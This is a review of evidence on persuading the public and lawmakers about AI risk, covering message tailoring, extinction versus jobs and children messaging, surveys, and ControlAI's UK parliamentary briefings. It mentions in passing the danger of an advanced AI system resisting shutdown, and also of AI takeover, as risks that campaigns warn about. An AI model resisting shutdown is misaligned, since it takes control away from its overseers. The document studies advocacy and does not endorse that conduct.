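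Newer AI systems are more persuasive, but it is unclear whether tailoring is the reason. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), conversations with chatbots released in 2025 raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video ad. The chatbots could respond to each person's objections, which is a form of tailoring. They also gave people far more to read, and the experiment did not include a generic conversation for comparison, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

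### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. It draws on research suggesting that liberals judge moral questions mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Van Beek's plea to "protect the presidency" from AI fits this approach because it presents regulation as a defence of authority.

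Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer produced much of the evidence. In 2013 they reported that conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection after reading about contamination and the need to keep nature pure, but not after reading about the duty to prevent harm. In 2015 they published six studies on issues including same-sex marriage and military spending. Most people asked to write arguments that would persuade the other side appealed to their own side's values. Conservatives responded better to an argument that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans than to one about equality. Feinberg and Willer think tailored arguments work by making a position seem consistent with the listener's values.

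Later results have been mixed. Martin Day and colleagues found in 2014 that moral framing strengthened opinions people already had. It changed minds in only one of their two studies, and only among conservatives. In 2023 Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer reported two experiments with more than 4,000 people in total. A fictional progressive candidate won more support by appealing to patriotism, family and tradition, and the increase came mostly from conservatives and moderates.

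Experiments like these usually compare an argument that fits the audience's values with one that fits the other side's. They are therefore better evidence that a mismatched argument is weak than that a matched one beats the best general argument. Reframing may help a campaigner less if they can choose a message both sides already accept, such as keeping AI under human control, than if their usual argument puts conservatives off.

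### Does the messenger matter?

Changing the messenger has made little difference in several large experiments. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text about the environmental benefits or harms of AI, attributed to a scientist or a journalist, and the fifth received no message. The choice of messenger clearly affected only one of many outcomes, people's interest in a refrigerator with AI features.

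The content mattered much more. The text about costs lowered people's expectations of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but it raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only about five points on a scale of the same length. People can evidently accept a new claim about AI without changing their views much on what the government should do.

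In the election ads that Hewitt and colleagues studied, no type of messenger was consistently more persuasive, whether a politician, a woman, a Republican, a healthcare worker or an ordinary person. But campaigns chose the messengers and may have used each where they expected it to work, so this comparison cannot isolate the messenger's effect. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to be told they were talking to either a person or an AI system. All were talking to the same chatbot, and the label made no difference.

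None of these experiments compared messengers as politically opposed as Steve Bannon and a progressive activist. Scientists and journalists are both conventional sources, and neither clearly belongs to the audience's side or the opposing one. Argyle and colleagues summarise earlier research suggesting that political information generally persuades people only when there are no strong signals about the sender's group. Avoiding a messenger the audience sees as an opponent may therefore matter more than finding one it especially likes. A messenger can also help in ways these experiments did not measure, such as getting the message onto a programme the audience watches.

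### A worked example

Suppose a campaign has $1 million to win votes for a candidate who supports AI regulation. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of making an ad at $15,000 and of testing it at $2.50 per participant, and they assume that an average ad wins one extra vote for every $200 of advertising. The other numbers in this example are assumptions.

If the campaign wants one broad message, it makes five ads for $75,000. It tests them on 6,000 people for $15,000, with 1,000 people watching each ad and 1,000 watching a placebo. That leaves $910,000, enough to win 4,550 votes with an average ad. If testing finds an ad 30% better than average, the campaign wins about 5,900 votes.

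If it wants three tailored messages, it makes and tests five ads for each of three groups. These costs triple to $270,000, which leaves $730,000 for advertising. The campaign also has to guess who belongs to which group. Let a be the share of people it classifies correctly, and g the extra persuasion from showing them the right tailored ad instead of the best broad one. If people in the wrong group see an ad that works only as well as an average one, then

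votes = (730,000 / 200) × [1.3a(1 + g) + (1 − a)].

| Extra persuasion from the right tailored ad (g) | Votes if everyone is in the right group | Votes if 70% are in the right group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,700 | 4,400 |
| 25% | 5,900 | 5,200 |
| 70% | 8,100 | 6,700 |

With 70% of people in the right group, tailored ads have to be about 45% more persuasive to match the 5,900 votes from the broad message. The best result from Tappin and colleagues would be more than enough. If tailoring adds nothing, as in the experiments with GPT-4, the campaign loses about a quarter of the votes it could have won.

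Larger campaigns can afford more tailoring because making and testing ads takes up a smaller share of their budget. With a budget of $5 million, tailored ads need to be only about 15% better to break even. A campaign with $1 million can also break even at about 15% by making just five ads, testing all of them on each group, and showing each group whichever works best. Making and testing those ads would cost $120,000.

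### Why effects shrink outside surveys

In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to watch a message, but a real campaign has to get their attention first. Chen and colleagues ran an ad on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, fewer than 1% wrote at least two messages in a conversation with the chatbot.

Effects also fade. In the same research, a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students raised support for lowering their college fees by about 13 points immediately, but by only about 5 points five weeks later. Chen and colleagues then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain if people saw the message as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median guess was 14%, which would reduce the five-point effect to 0.7 points. These are informed guesses, and they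 ranged from 1% to 60%, so it is very uncertain how survey effects translate to real campaigns.

Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, at the door or in other ways. They found that the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was about zero, with two kinds of exception. Campaigns that contacted voters long before election day had an immediate effect that later faded. Campaigns also had an effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. The second exception is evidence for choosing carefully whom to contact, which differs from giving each group its own argument.

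Digital advertising has produced similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned voting precincts to receive online ads, which people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share. Aggarwal et al. (2023) concluded from another field experiment that even large digital campaigns probably have modest effects on which side's supporters turn out to vote. But a climate advertising trial among Republicans did appear to change beliefs outside a survey, though beliefs may be easier to change than votes.

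Most survey experiments show people one side of an argument, while voters in a contested campaign hear both. Hewitt and colleagues note that an ad's effect may depend on what the other side has recently said. For example, AI companies' allies can answer a message about safety by warning that regulation would help China. A message that does best when tested alone may therefore lose its advantage once people hear the reply. A campaign can check for this cheaply by showing test participants the strongest opposing ad as well as its own.

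## Which AI risk messages move the general public?

Campaigners who fear that AI could wipe out humanity disagree about whether to lead with that fear in public. Trippenbach and colleagues would lead with lost jobs and harm to children, problems people already recognise, and use public concern about them to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. They argue that a popular movement built around catastrophe would be hard to create and might backfire.

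Others want messages to the public to mention extinction explicitly, as MIRI's cinema campaign and the statement ControlAI puts to lawmakers do. PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, argues that policymakers already hear convincing arguments but "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk". A member of the European Parliament told the group that they agreed but could not act without public support.

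Both sides want public pressure, but they disagree over whether people angry about chatbots or layoffs will press for laws that prevent a catastrophe. A campaigner therefore needs to know which message changes more minds, and what the people it persuades go on to support.

### How people ranked 18 messages

The main evidence for leading with jobs and children is Seismic's MaxDiff test of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Seismic wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes. Respondents chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Seismic weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

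| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children |
| Children | Second, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
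| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Extinction | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six |

Extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The ranking for the 18 to 24 group is uncertain because the sample probably included only a little over a hundred people that age.

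One badly received message can also lower a whole theme's average. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without one message, in which a speaker recalls that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The low score for extinction could likewise depend partly on how Seismic worded three sentences. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, and that messages about jobs and children did well in several styles.

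Jobs may be a less useful campaign topic than their first-place ranking suggests. People in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own jobs. Children's safety appealed to supporters of both parties. Participants repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, Megan Garcia's son, as examples of the worst that could happen.

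A survey from the same month, reported in Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?*, used a different list of dangers and produced a different ranking. It asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 dangers one at a time. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, while jobs came fourth, superintelligence 13th and relationships with AI companions 15th. The list had no item on chatbots harming children. Jobs may have come first in Seismic's test partly because that test did not include misinformation or surveillance as themes, but superintelligence ranked low in both studies.

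A low rank does not mean that people are indifferent. Average concern about superintelligence in Travis M.'s survey was still above "somewhat concerned".

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, in which people's ratings of an argument only roughly predicted its effect on their estimates of AI risk. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read an argument, and then estimated it again. One of the 11 arguments was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

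### Why extinction ranks low

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe and dismiss the message. This idea comes from terror management theory, research on how people cope with knowing they will die. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. The third is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

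Fear of death does not explain the ranking well. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they outranked inequality, and the stories that focus groups found most powerful were about teenagers who had died. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they rejected the extinction statement, the most common answer was that other problems mattered more. This answer is only weak evidence against the fear-of-death explanation, since people may not notice or report their own defensiveness.

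Personal relevance is at best part of the explanation. In Travis M.'s survey, 43% of people were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, and only 2% were more concerned about their own lives. Misinformation and surveillance, which ranked near the top, are mostly dangers to society. These dangers, like lost jobs, may worry people because they have already seen examples of them.

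None of these studies tests the explanation about exponential growth. A simpler explanation for the low ranking is that people think extinction is unlikely and would rather act on a danger they expect to happen.

### What people believe after reading about extinction

Extinction messages change what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either extinction, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ more in content than in tone.

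People who read about extinction gave higher ratings of AI's ability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects are small, but Trippenbach and colleagues would expect lower ratings if people defensively rejected the message.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some AI ethics researchers fear. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, that rating rose by 0.11 points, a change that chance could easily explain.

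In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes people as much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. People thought the present harms were more likely, and that AI was more capable of causing them. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked how large the impact would be if each harm did occur, people rated extinction and immediate harms about equally. Extinction would be far worse than misinformation, so people may have rated its impact too low because they did not believe it would happen.

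These experiments remove one reason to avoid talking about extinction, but they do not show that extinction is the better message. The first two experiments also included questions about a petition or AI policy, but the article focuses on beliefs about risk.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

For a master's study at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups and measured their support for policies. Three groups each read a different article about how powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was purely frightening, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce the danger, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing.

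The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was about a third of the control group's. But readers also found this article less credible.

All three articles increased support for a US federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but its lead over the other two could be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work supported it more. This may help explain why the hopeful article did well, since a message that describes only the danger gives people no reason to think a law could prevent it.

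The study used only one article for each emotion, so something other than tone may have caused the differences. Johanna randomised the articles but only measured people's feelings, so the link between a feeling and support for a policy is a correlation. Johanna also cautions that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. All three articles were about catastrophe, so the study cannot show whether an article about jobs would have worked better. It does suggest that a catastrophe message can raise support for regulation, at least for a few minutes.

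Warnings might also make people doubt safety testing, a policy that campaigners want. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and other large-scale dangers from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on losing control of AI, the subject closest to human extinction, did not clearly change.

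The result on testing is less reliable than the result on society because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, but the same question about society. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change in questions. If the effect is real, campaigners who want compulsory safety tests would need to explain how the tests would help.

The study was mainly designed to test whether describing AI in human terms, for example as a system that "thinks", affects readers. It made little difference to the other 718 participants. As in Seismic's test, the text's subject seemed to matter more than how it was written.

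### Small effects and counterarguments

Written arguments can have very small effects. In AI Impacts' main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate of the risk after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change, raised estimates more than arguments about AI systems becoming hostile or superior agents.

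An appeal to expert opinion did worst, although the best-known statement on extinction risk relies on famous signatories. A reader suggested that the wording was to blame. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while the participants' own average was 24%, so the lower figure may have reassured some of them.

In its first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 then lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a reply from opponents could cancel out an extinction message.

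Asking people whether a text changed their minds can make its effect look much larger than it is. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. In a separate experiment, Travis M. randomly gave half of the participants a fuller description of each danger, with examples, and the other half a one-sentence definition. The fuller descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. The studies differ in other ways, but people are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and they can often guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

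### An hour with a speaker

A longer and more personal appeal may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

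Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

The median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median rose 20 points when the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. But 61% of people chose the same range both times, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

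Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

The Harvard talk had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The audience was also unusual from the start. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. The talk is therefore better evidence that a talk can strengthen the concern of interested people than that it can persuade the general public.

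### Asking for a pause or a ban

The best message may depend on what a campaign asks for. In Johanna's study, the frightening article did most to increase support for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems. People who felt more hopeful after reading supported a pause less. Hopeful messages might therefore work better in a campaign for a regulator than in one for a pause, although the evidence for this is thin.

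An older study, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, asked about a pause on training systems more advanced than GPT-4. In one group, support for a government-imposed pause rose from 70% to 80% after people saw a news item on the subject. But the researchers compared the same people before and after, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Among people who read a Fox News article, the median stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause did not change.

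Support for a ban also depends on the alternatives offered. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, described in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or almost no regulation. The institute also varied the wording to check whether voters' preferences held. Someone who agrees with a ban when it is the only option may prefer a guaranteed off-switch when that is offered too.

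*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured support for slowing down AI separately from support for banning advanced forms of it. The ban score averages answers to questions about AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient robots or AI. A campaign against superintelligence would need to look at these answers individually, since a person could want to ban sentient robots for different reasons.

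### A jobs message that helped Democrats

The largest test of jobs messages, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), measured support for Democrats. It combined polls with experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos. Videos that presented AI as a threat from a rigged economy raised that support more than videos on other topics did.

An example script begins with the claim that "within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs". It accuses large corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It then promises a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and protected housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires.

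*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, calls the research a Democratic messaging document and objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis. The script does not name a source for the figure. If the figure is false or exaggerated, that may be part of why the video worked, in which case an accurate version would persuade fewer people.

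ITIF is also right that some questions forced an artificial choice. In one, people chose between helping workers, even if that limited companies' profits, and supporting innovation, even if companies profited while eliminating jobs. Overall, 58% chose helping workers and 20% chose supporting innovation, but many people might want both.

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. ITIF argues that Blue Rose primed people by describing the economy as rigged, but the question about a rigged economy also let people answer that the country was mostly fair. Blue Rose asked that question in December, three months before the one about workers and profits. ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. But ITIF was selective too, because on another question in the same report, 39% were pessimistic and 18% optimistic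 about AI's long-term impact on society.

Survey wording can inflate concern. In Blue Rose's March 2026 survey, 56% worried that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year, while only 52% worried about losing a job at all. The first figure should not be higher, because anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. Mentioning AI seems to have added some worry.

The main problem for campaigners who want AI safety laws is that Blue Rose measured shifts towards the Democrats, not support for those laws. A voter who shifted after seeing the script may have liked the promise of free healthcare, and may have no opinion on safety tests. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the AI threat from the effects of the attack on billionaires or the promised benefits.

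### Does concern about present harms carry over?

Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger over harms such as suicides linked to chatbots to create demand for safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Once governments have the staff and powers to enforce such rules, they could use both against catastrophic risks too. Their model is environmentalism, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together in one political agenda.

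People who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others. In Travis M.'s survey, concern about each of the 16 dangers was positively correlated with concern about every other, with an average correlation of 0.48. One underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Hoes and Gilardi found that concern about extinction and concern about immediate harms formed two distinct factors. Both results can be true, since distinct worries can still tend to occur in the same people.

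Worry is also linked to policy preferences. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed 14,239 observations and found that people's perception of AI risk predicted their preferences about regulation more strongly than their left-right political position did.

But these are correlations. An anxious person may worry about both jobs and superintelligence, and making that person more worried about jobs might not change their opinion of superintelligence. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, extinction headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third experiment. Trippenbach and colleagues hope concern will spread the other way, from immediate harms to superintelligence.

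Internet search data provide more weak evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly in August 2025, when the press was covering Adam Raine's suicide and searches for "AI suicide" jumped. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the small rise as a side effect of the larger one. Some people who read about a chatbot and a teenager may have then looked up larger dangers, but the data cannot show whether the same people made both searches.

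The remedies people want are a more serious obstacle. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from losing jobs to AI, 54% wanted it to create well-paid jobs and 17% wanted direct payments. Neither would make a dangerous AI system safer. Concern about children could lead to age limits on chatbots, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign might get no further than that. Even compulsory testing would help only if the law covered the right dangers. A test of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager does not show whether a more advanced system would resist shutdown.

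Campaigners could connect present and future AI risks in a single message. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked with both conservatives and liberals moved from current harms to emerging problems and then to future catastrophe. Viewers' approval of that story does not show that they came to support stricter laws.

To test carry-over directly, researchers could randomly assign people to read a message about jobs, children or extinction, or an unrelated text, and then ask all of them about the same policies. The policies should include one that addresses only present harms, such as age limits, and one aimed at catastrophe, such as a ban on superintelligence. If support for the ban is near 50%, the experiment would need about 9,800 people in each of the four groups, or about 39,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting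 a two-point difference between two messages. Asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce that number, and asking again several weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

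## What works with lawmakers?

The best evidence on how to interest lawmakers in AI comes from a field experiment that Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and invited them to a webinar. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only background on the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. The competition story was about growing rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

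Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, emails with expert information raised engagement by 28%, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff report that the economic and ethical versions did equally well, regardless of party. Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

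Percentage increases like these can describe many offices or few, depending on the starting rate. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and its effects on health. About 3.2% clicked through to a policy brief and 0.3% asked to consult a researcher. If 3.2% of offices also engaged with Schiff and Schiff's control emails, 4.1% engaged with expert information and 4.3% with a story, or about ten extra offices per thousand emailed. Schiff and Schiff's true starting rate was probably somewhat higher, because with about 2,400 offices per group, a rise from 3.2% to 4.1% would be hard to tell from chance. At a starting rate of 10%, the gain would be about 30 offices per thousand.

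The experiment suggests that an organisation interests more offices by using either stories or facts than by only introducing itself. It does not show that stories work better than facts, because at these rates the margin of error on the difference between the two is several times the difference itself.

A click also doesn't show support for a policy, since it may come from a junior staff member or an opponent checking the other side's arguments. Nor do more opens necessarily lead to more clicks. When Purtle and colleagues added figures on how common maltreatment was in the legislator's own state and what it cost, the share of recipients who opened the first email rose from 18.5% to 22.8%, but clicks and requests for a consultation did not increase. The rise occurred only among Democrats. Even that result is shaky, because the researchers randomised whole states and the difference was no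 longer significant once they accounted for this. State figures without the costs did worse than national ones, with 14.8% opening the email, so local detail alone did not help.

Emails can change what legislators say in public. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* reports a trial in which researchers emailed fact sheets to state legislators on health committees for a year during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those legislators published 24% more social media posts containing research language about the disease than a control group.

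Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* suggests that lawmakers may find an email inauthentic when the sender tells someone else's story. Campaigners against AI risk usually tell other people's stories, but Schiff and Schiff's emails did too and still outperformed the control.

### Briefings and who gives them

Adam Zelizer measured whether legislators publicly added their names to bills as cosponsors, which is closer to a vote. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern US state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators in person. He prepared material on 16 real bills and briefed each legislator on four picked at random, using the other 12 as a comparison. Each briefing consisted of a one-page report per bill and about 15 minutes of discussion.

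In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) reports that briefing legislators on a bill raised cosponsorship by 60%. That was about five percentage points, or one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. When Zelizer criticised one badly drafted bill, the legislators he briefed became less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. The briefings moved legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but did not convince unlikely supporters.

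These were mostly popular proposals to help veterans that would cost money. One would have extended a college scholarship for students in military training. A short explanation may be enough for a legislator who likes a bill but doesn't know what it does, but it may not remove the opposition that a proposal to restrict one of the world's richest industries faces.

Campaigners are also outsiders, whereas Zelizer worked for the legislators' own caucus. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether this difference matters in *The Limits of Lobbying*. In 2016 they had a caucus staffer and an outside advocate give the same information about veterans' bills to different, randomly chosen legislators. The advocate was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but his briefings had no detectable effect. The staffer's briefings raised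 support by about four points. The researchers conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists.

That contrast is less certain than their conclusion suggests. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018) gives adjusted estimates of 4.4 points for the staffer (standard error 3.7) and 0.7 points for the advocate (standard error 3.6). Neither is clearly different from zero or from the other. The staffer's unadjusted effect was much larger, but partly because the staffer happened to get two popular bills more often. The 2015 experiment is better evidence that an insider's briefing works.

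Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a north-eastern state, each with about 200 legislators, in which lobbyists for colleges emailed them information and asked for a supportive tweet. The lobbying had no significant effect in any of the three, and in the last one nobody in either group tweeted. All four experiments concerned bills or budget items that legislators were already considering. Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter more at an earlier stage, when it can put a subject on the agenda or shape the wording of a bill. AI campaigners often work at that stage.

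Legislators also influence each other. In 2016 Zelizer studied pairs of legislators who shared an outer office, where their assistants talked all day. He told Grossmann (2022), in the podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that briefing one legislator affected the office mate about 60% as much as the person briefed. He expects less spillover on contested issues, where legislators already know more. In the same podcast Christian Fong, who studies the US Congress, reported that when a member joined a committee mid-session, the member's usual cosponsors voted with them about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. A campaign with time for only a few briefings might therefore start with the members whom others consult.

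### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

ControlAI has built its UK campaign around personal briefings. Its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they began writing to parliamentarians to offer briefings. At each one, staff, usually in pairs, explained why superintelligence might cause human extinction, then asked the parliamentarian to sign the campaign statement. They next encouraged signatories to speak publicly, and finally to question ministers or propose laws in Parliament.

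The campaign statement paraphrases the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction risk, welcomes specialised AI for science and medicine, warns that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security", and calls for the binding regulation that the UK has promised. A lawmaker can sign it without believing that extinction is likely, and a supporter of the government can treat it as a reminder of the government's own promise.

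By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author that compares the campaign with others. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That means about 46 MPs had signed, or 7% of the House of Commons. Roughly three full-time staff did the parliamentary work.

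Of the parliamentarians who had a meeting and had not previously supported the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. This rate is high, but it applies only to people who agreed to meet. If a tenth of those invited accept and half of that group signs, the campaign wins over 5% of the people it approached. Those who accept are probably more curious about AI, or already more worried, than those who don't reply.

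Meetings also don't account for every signature. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and even if every one had been with a non-supporter, a 48.5% signing rate would have produced about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so people must have signed some other way, such as by replying to an email or following a colleague.

Emails from constituents explain only a few of the lawmakers' signatures for ControlAI's campaign. The group's UK subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these directly won five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. *Superintelligent AI*, on ControlAI's website, says that lawmakers support the campaign partly because "they have received thousands of messages from people like you". The emails may also have helped indirectly by making MPs more willing to accept a meeting. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment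 in which calls from constituents seemed to persuade some state legislators, while calls from an interest group's staff did not.

ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings fairly easily. It could take 160 parliamentarians who have agreed to a meeting, brief a random half immediately and the other half three months later, and count each group's signatures just before the second half have their meetings. If 48.5% of the first group and 5% of the second had signed by then, the difference would be about 43 points with a margin of error of about 12, so even this small sample would be enough to detect an effect that large. The result would apply only to parliamentarians willing to meet, and some of the second group might sign because colleagues in the first group had told them about the briefings.

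### What ControlAI learned

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, describes that work in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because signing felt riskier when nobody else had done it. The number of supporters then grew steadily to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began to introduce colleagues, and each new signature took less effort.

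This pattern fits Zelizer's finding that positions spread between legislators who know each other. Growth could also have sped up because AI was in the news more. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development made parliamentarians more receptive.

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A single backbencher can't control the development of superintelligence, and someone who hears only about the danger may go home worried and do nothing. So García Martínez now explains early in the conversation what a lawmaker can do next. This lesson resembles Johanna's finding that people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. However, ControlAI has not compared briefings with and without a next step.

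García Martínez expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently but found little difference. A politician's background in computer science, interest in problems that require international cooperation, or child working in technology affected a meeting more than their party did. García Martínez therefore gives every party the same message. Schiff and Schiff saw the same lack of party difference among US legislators, but their experiment took place in 2021. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff have since examined how party divisions emerged in early US AI policymaking in *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

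The word "extinction" put off fewer parliamentarians than insiders expected. When ControlAI first showed the statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff, they predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it.

The signatures do not show that the word helped, because ControlAI never offered a version without it. Perhaps 60% of those briefed would have signed a milder text. The statement also attributes the warning to Nobel laureates and company heads, which lets a politician repeat it without vouching for it. A test with 80 parliamentarians per version would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so it could detect a large effect in either direction but not a small one.

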